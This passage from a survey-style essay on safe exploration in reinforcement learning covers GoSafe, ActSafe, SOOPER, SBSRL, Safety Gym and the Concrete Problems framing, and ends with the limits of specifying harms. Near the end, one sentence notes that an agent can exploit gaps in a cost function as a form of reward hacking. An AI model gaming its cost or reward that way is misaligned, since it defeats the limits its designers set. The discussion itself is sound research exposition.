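A seed also confines the search to the safe region connected to it, as on the strip with the unsafe dip. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), including Turchetta, point out that when the options are settings for a robot's controller, this limit arises partly because SafeOpt treats each trial as a single event that turns out safe or unsafe. But a robot takes time to fail, and an operator who monitors it can intervene. Even if unsafe settings separate two safe groups, the robot can still try the second group if something stops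 it before it fails.

GoSafe uses this by recording which settings are safe from which starting states. It has three stages and always runs the first one that can still make progress.

1. It runs SafeOpt on the controller settings, always from the robot's normal starting state.
2. It explores combinations of settings and starting states that it can already certify. This shows which settings can serve as a backup from which states.
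3. It tries settings from anywhere in the search space, including ones it cannot certify, and watches the robot's state. If the robot reaches the border of the states for which it has a backup, GoSafe switches to the backup controller.

When the third stage finds a new safe region, GoSafe returns to the first two to explore it. Baumann and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions about the robot's dynamics, GoSafe converges to the best safe setting overall, with a high probability of no failures along the way. They demonstrated it on a Furuta pendulum, which is attached to an arm that the controller rotates to balance it.

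The second stage requires a grid over the robot's possible states, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. GoSafeOpt avoids the grid by collecting backups from runs it has to make anyway. If a certified controller takes the robot safely through a state, switching to that controller whenever the robot is in that state must also be safe, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller. Every state along a safe run therefore has a backup. Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints, a system too complex for GoSafe, and reported that it performed considerably better than SafeOpt.

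Both methods still need a safe seed. GoSafeOpt also needs frequent measurements of the robot's state and a known bound on how far the robot can move between them, or it may switch too late. Safety must also depend on the state at each moment, such as the distance to an obstacle. With a limit on total fuel, the robot could use an acceptable amount before the switch and another after it, and still exceed the limit overall.

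This does not help SafeMDP's rover cross unsafe ground. GoSafe can jump between distant controller settings without passing through the ones in between. A rover can reach the far side of a crater only by driving there, and a backup cannot make that drive safe if every route is unsafe.

### Knowing where each action leads

If a wheel slips, a rover that relies on SafeMDP or GoOSE may end up in an uncertified square with no certified way back.

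Turchetta worked on unknown dynamics soon after SafeMDP. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues let the agent learn how its actions change its state by modeling the dynamics with a GP. They define safety as stability, which they certify with a Lyapunov function v that is zero at a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright, and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers v throughout the region where v(x) ≤ c, the system can never leave that region and eventually settles at the target.

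The agent does not know exactly where a step leads, so it checks that v falls even for the worst next state within the confidence intervals. Measurements inside the region narrow the intervals, so the check succeeds for a larger c. In simulation, the method improved a neural network controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. The method needs a suitable Lyapunov function and an initial safe controller. Its definition of safety suits balancing better than travelling through unknown terrain.

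*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, including Turchetta, brought back a kind of returnability. The agent plans several steps ahead and surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true one. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the safety constraints, and the last must lie inside a region where a known controller keeps the system safe. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one into the safe region. Uncertainty grows with every predicted step, so long plans quickly become too cautious to be useful. The paper's theorem guarantees safety, but not that the agent will explore everything it safely could.

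SageMPC, by Prajapat and colleagues, combines this style of planning with a proof of full exploration, but it assumes the agent knows its own dynamics and has to learn only which places are safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) extends guaranteed exploration to unknown dynamics. Its algorithm maintains pessimistic and optimistic sets of policies, much as GoOSE does with states. After a limited number of rounds, the pessimistic set is meant to contain a counterpart to every policy that is safe by a small margin, though the counterpart may take slightly longer. The algorithm cannot reach safe policies that are disconnected from the known ones, because finding them could require running unsafe policies.

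Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, adapt GoOSE itself to random movement. They keep its two safe sets and its goal-directed choice of measurements, but change the tests for reachability and returnability. A state counts as returnable only if the agent can head back to the known safe set and eventually arrive, with no chance of leaving the certified states on the way. The agent may make a move only if every state where it might land is safe and returnable. If moving right from position 1 on the strip sometimes carries the agent to position 3, it must certify position 3 as well before making that move.

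Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials on eight simulated maps with extremely noisy movement. The robot made its intended move with probability 0.35 and otherwise slid to one of the two neighbouring diagonals. Their method reached the goal every time without entering an unsafe state. GoOSE, which they had modified to check its next intended state and replan if necessary, succeeded in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. The large gap is unsurprising because GoOSE was not designed for such noise, but it shows how much GoOSE's guarantee depends on predictable movement.

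The new method still requires the probability of each outcome, and its full guarantee covers only a finite grid. In continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the returnability condition to keep the computation manageable, so the robot can get stuck. Over 425 runs in such spaces, their method reached the goal in 70% and became unsafe in 7%, while the modified GoOSE reached the goal in 42% and became unsafe in 50%. When their method also lowered β each time it ran out of places to explore, it reached the goal in 88% of runs and became unsafe in 10%.

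Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to poorly chosen GP parameters. They also cite the SafeMDP and GoOSE experiments as evidence that a fixed β is enough in practice, the inference Fiedler and colleagues had disputed two years earlier.

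## AI safety research and the move to deep reinforcement learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cited Turchetta's SafeMDP preprint in the same month that the preprint appeared, June 2016. Safe exploration was one of the paper's five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine learning system did not intend.

### How AI safety researchers stated the problem

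In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues ask how an agent can explore without causing harm, especially irreversible harm, that outweighs the value of what it learns. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They think a little prior knowledge is often enough to predict which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

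Engineers usually deal with such dangers by hard-coding a response. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a built-in routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. An agent running a power grid could fail in too many ways to list, so Amodei and colleagues wanted a more principled approach. They described six routes:

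- Risk-sensitive objectives make the agent care about rare disasters as well as its average reward.
- Expert demonstrations reduce how much the agent has to explore.
- Simulation lets the agent learn about dangers before it acts in the real world.
- Bounded exploration lets the agent act freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm or leaves a way to recover.
- A trusted policy limits the agent to actions from which that policy could recover.
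- Human oversight has a person check risky actions, although the agent may act too often or too fast for this.

Amodei and colleagues cite SafeMDP under bounded exploration, alongside Moldovan and Abbeel, for the idea that safety means staying where actions are reversible. They cite Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig for the idea of a separate safety function, although SafeMDP has one too. Amodei and colleagues suggest adapting such methods to more advanced systems. They also ask for a broad set of test environments, because an agent might overfit to the pitfalls of a single Mars simulation.

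### DeepMind's island test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind turned eight safety problems into grid worlds no larger than 10 by 10 cells. They considered three definitions of safe exploration: being able to return to a safe state, which they credited to Moldovan and Abbeel; satisfying a side constraint, which they credited to Turchetta and colleagues; and achieving a minimum reward. They chose the side constraint. They thus took the safety threshold from SafeMDP, from which Amodei and colleagues had earlier taken returnability.

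In their test, a robot has to cross an island to a goal. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and every step costs 1. The robot also receives a reading of its distance from the nearest water, counted in moves, and must keep this above zero even while it is learning. This reading suits SafeMDP well because one move changes the distance by at most 1, so a reading of 2 means that every neighbouring cell is dry.

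Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose actions or estimate their value. Leike and colleagues trained two such agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times. Both ignored the distance reading because they had no mechanism for using it. The result confirms that ordinary training is unsafe, but it doesn't show how hard the test would be for an agent designed to obey the constraint.

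Leike and colleagues also argued that problems like this one deserve less priority than faulty reward functions. Maximizing reward leads an agent to stop falling into the water, but it doesn't lead the agent to correct a reward function that its designers got wrong. This argument is weaker for safe exploration than for other problems, because the agent learns to avoid the damage only after causing it. The agents on the island did learn to avoid the water, but on real hardware they would have broken more than a hundred robots in the process.

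In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety covers much more than existential risk and continues ordinary safety engineering. Their table of influential work lists GoOSE as one of two examples for "unsafe exploration". They chose the examples by Google Scholar citations as of 27 January 2024, but the table does not give the counts. GoOSE's inclusion shows that it is well known among papers on the problem, though some of its citations may come from control engineers rather than AI safety researchers.

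### Why the original methods do not scale

The adaptation to advanced systems that Amodei and colleagues hoped for proved difficult. Exact GP predictions require work that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as much computation. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, conclude that this restricts SafeMDP and its successors to small state spaces or short tasks. They replace the GP with a weighted average of nearby measurements y:

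f̂(s) = Σᵢ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(s, sᵢ)

The weight K is zero beyond a chosen distance λ. The agent stores both sums for every state, so a new measurement changes only the sums for states within λ, however many measurements came before. The error is at most Lλ, where L is the Lipschitz constant, plus a noise term that shrinks as data accumulates. The Lλ term doesn't shrink with more data because the average includes states whose true values differ. On grid worlds and Martian terrain, the new algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a GP method, in a fraction of the time and without a safety violation.

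The algorithm also needs a finite grid of states. If every variable can take 100 values, a rover's position on a map gives 10,000 states, but the angles of a seven-jointed robot arm give 10¹⁴. SafeOpt avoids this grid when it tunes a controller by searching over policies instead of states. But a neural network policy can have millions of parameters, and *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods which explicitly maintain a safe set only work for policies with a few, such as PID controllers, which have three.

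### Limiting the expected cost

Many deep reinforcement learning researchers got around these obstacles by defining safety differently. In a constrained MDP, actions have costs as well as rewards, and the agent looks for a policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost, and d is the limit. In robot navigation, each collision might cost 1. The agent can estimate both totals by running its policy, so it needs neither a grid nor an explicit safe set.

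OpenAI's Safety Gym made this a standard way to test safe exploration. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the benchmark records their costs separately from their rewards. The benchmark's definition of safety is looser than SafeMDP's, which applies to every state the agent visits. If the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode, a policy that crashes once in every ten episodes satisfies it.

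A limit on the final policy also does not protect the robot before training ends. According to As and colleagues, the usual deep learning methods for constrained MDPs do not ensure safety during learning, which was the original problem.

### A teacher that intervenes

Turchetta himself moved beyond GP models of safety in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), written with Kolobov and colleagues. They argued that the smoothness assumptions and probabilistic guarantees of existing methods do not suit problems such as autonomous driving. This criticism also applies to SafeMDP and GoOSE.

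Their alternative is an automatic teacher that supervises the learning agent, or student. The teacher has a library of interventions that take over when the student gets into a dangerous situation and return it to a safe state. The teacher requires no prior knowledge of how to do the task or how the environment works.

The teacher's choice of intervention affects how quickly the student learns. For example, always sending the student back to the start is safe but gives it little practice at the later parts of the task. The teacher therefore observes students' progress and learns which intervention to use at each stage. This sequence of interventions is the curriculum. Turchetta and his co-authors tested the idea on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing simulation. In both, the teacher found curricula that let students learn safely and efficiently.

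This removes the need for a smooth safety function, but someone has to supply interventions that detect danger in time and reliably prevent it. Such interventions are easy to design for Frozen Lake, but designing them may be most of the difficulty for a car in traffic.

### Pessimism with larger models

Krause's group has since returned to learning about danger from data, using models that can handle larger problems. ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, learns how actions change the state and how uncertain those predictions are. The agent may run a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit under every model f that is consistent with the data:

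max_f J_c(π, f) ≤ d

This applies SafeOpt's worst-case reasoning to whole policies. Since the condition is part of the optimisation problem, the agent never has to list the safe policies.

ActSafe works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and chooses safe policies that lead to places where its predictions are most uncertain. The new data rules out some of the models, so more policies can be shown to be safe. The agent then looks for the policy with the most reward. For dynamics modeled with a GP, As and colleagues prove that the policy stays within the cost limit in every episode, with high probability, and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable. The proof relies on the same kinds of assumptions as SafeOpt's, with a set of policies as the safe seed.

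For larger problems, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the GP, and the disagreement between the networks serves as the measure of uncertainty. The proof extends to such models only if this measure is reliable, which is hard to establish for neural networks.

With GPs, ActSafe learned to control a pendulum and a pole on a cart in ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that relied on the average prediction earned more reward but was unsafe. With neural networks and camera images, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than three other methods on Safety Gym tasks, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of the three. But every agent had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations did not count, because an untrained network cannot predict what is dangerous. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, and As and colleagues compare it to a supervised setting.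 Still, protection matters most at this early stage, when the agent has learned the least.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start instead from a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on existing data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act only while

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < d

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 10 and a car has already incurred a cost of 4. If the estimate for the next action is 5, the new policy may take it. If the estimate is 7, the total would be 11, so the cautious policy takes over. The full formula also discounts later costs. This check resembles the trusted-policy approach in *Concrete Problems*.

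The new policy improves by practising in a learned simulation, where it can make dangerous mistakes without consequences. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would then earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better alone. A bonus for visiting uncertain places replaces ActSafe's separate exploration stage. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy's reward.

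In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and matched or beat every competitor that also did so. The dynamics of these tasks differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER then trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five training runs, it respected the limit and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward. The car experiment is better evidence than simulation, but SOOPER's safety guarantee depends on the cautious policy being safe from the start.

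The worst-case test itself is also hard to carry out. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that finding the worst plausible model is generally intractable, so practical versions of methods like ActSafe approximate it in ways that lose the original guarantee. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M random models and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter cost limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is close to the true dynamics with probability 1 − δ. The theorem requires

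M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, B bounds the RKHS norm, and φ increases with how close the match must be. Even with φ set to zero, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, this means about 14,000 models for four state variables and more than 10¹⁸ for twenty.

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples required can be large, but report that far fewer are enough in practice. On a real race car with 45-dimensional observations, a neural network ensemble stayed within the limit over three training runs, while a version that used only the average prediction incurred higher costs. There is a similar gap between theory and practice in SafeOpt, where engineers use fixed values for β instead of the formula.

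### Harms that nobody listed

All of these methods require someone to define harm. A SafeMDP agent can learn where the danger is, but its designer must choose what it measures. A rover that measures slope can discover an unmapped crater, but it will also drive over a fragile instrument on flat ground because the slope there is safe. Amodei and colleagues worried that designers would fail to anticipate some kinds of catastrophe, and SafeMDP does not help with those.

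Requiring the safety function to be smooth causes another difficulty. A wet mop is harmless a centimetre away from an electrical outlet and dangerous inside it, so a sensor that detects only shocks gives no warning as the mop approaches. The designer could use the distance to the outlet as the safety function, as Leike and colleagues used the distance to water, but only after recognising outlets as a hazard. A constrained MDP can assign a cost to the shock itself, and SBSRL's theorem does not require that cost to be smooth, but the designer still has to include it.

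Returnability is the part of SafeMDP that depends least on such a list. SafeMDP would avoid breaking a vase even if the safety function did not account for vases, because no action can mend a broken vase and so no path leads back to the safe set. This works only if the state records whether the vase is intact and the agent knows which actions would break it. The rule would also forbid harmless irreversible actions, such as using up soap, but it offers some protection against harms that nobody specified. Leike and colleagues proposed a similar penalty on irreversible actions to address side effects.

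The newer deep learning methods have largely dropped the requirement that the agent be able to undo its actions. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all learn in episodes, and something outside the algorithm resets the agent after each one. SOOPER's cautious policy keeps the total cost within the limit, but it doesn't have to be able to undo what the agent has done. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list learning without resets as an open problem.

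Defenders of these methods reply that a guarantee must start from a stated assumption. Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can then be certified as safe. Wendl and colleagues add that a separate constraint stops the agent from earning reward through harmful behaviour, a form of reward hacking. The first argument is convincing, but the second holds only for harms that the constraint measures, because an agent can exploit gaps in the cost function as well as in the reward function.

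*Concrete Problems* partly supports the defenders. Amodei and colleagues class harms missing from the objective separately, as negative side effects, and describe safe exploration as a case where the objective is right but the agent knows too little. By that definition, SafeMDP solves a restricted version of the safe exploration problem. But they also discuss unforeseen failures under safe exploration, so the two problems are not fully separate.

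Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that this framing of accidents leaves out the people involved. They treat two fatal car crashes as failures of safe exploration, because the companies were collecting data for their driving systems on public roads. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could have monitored operators but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in 2016, a Tesla driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot.

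Neither car was choosing uncertain actions to learn from them, so the crashes are weak evidence about exploration algorithms. They are stronger evidence against relying on human oversight, one of the six approaches listed in *Concrete Problems*. They also matter for Turchetta's methods, because people have to supply the safe seed, the Lipschitz constant and the safety function, and a company that neglects its own monitoring may not check these carefully either.
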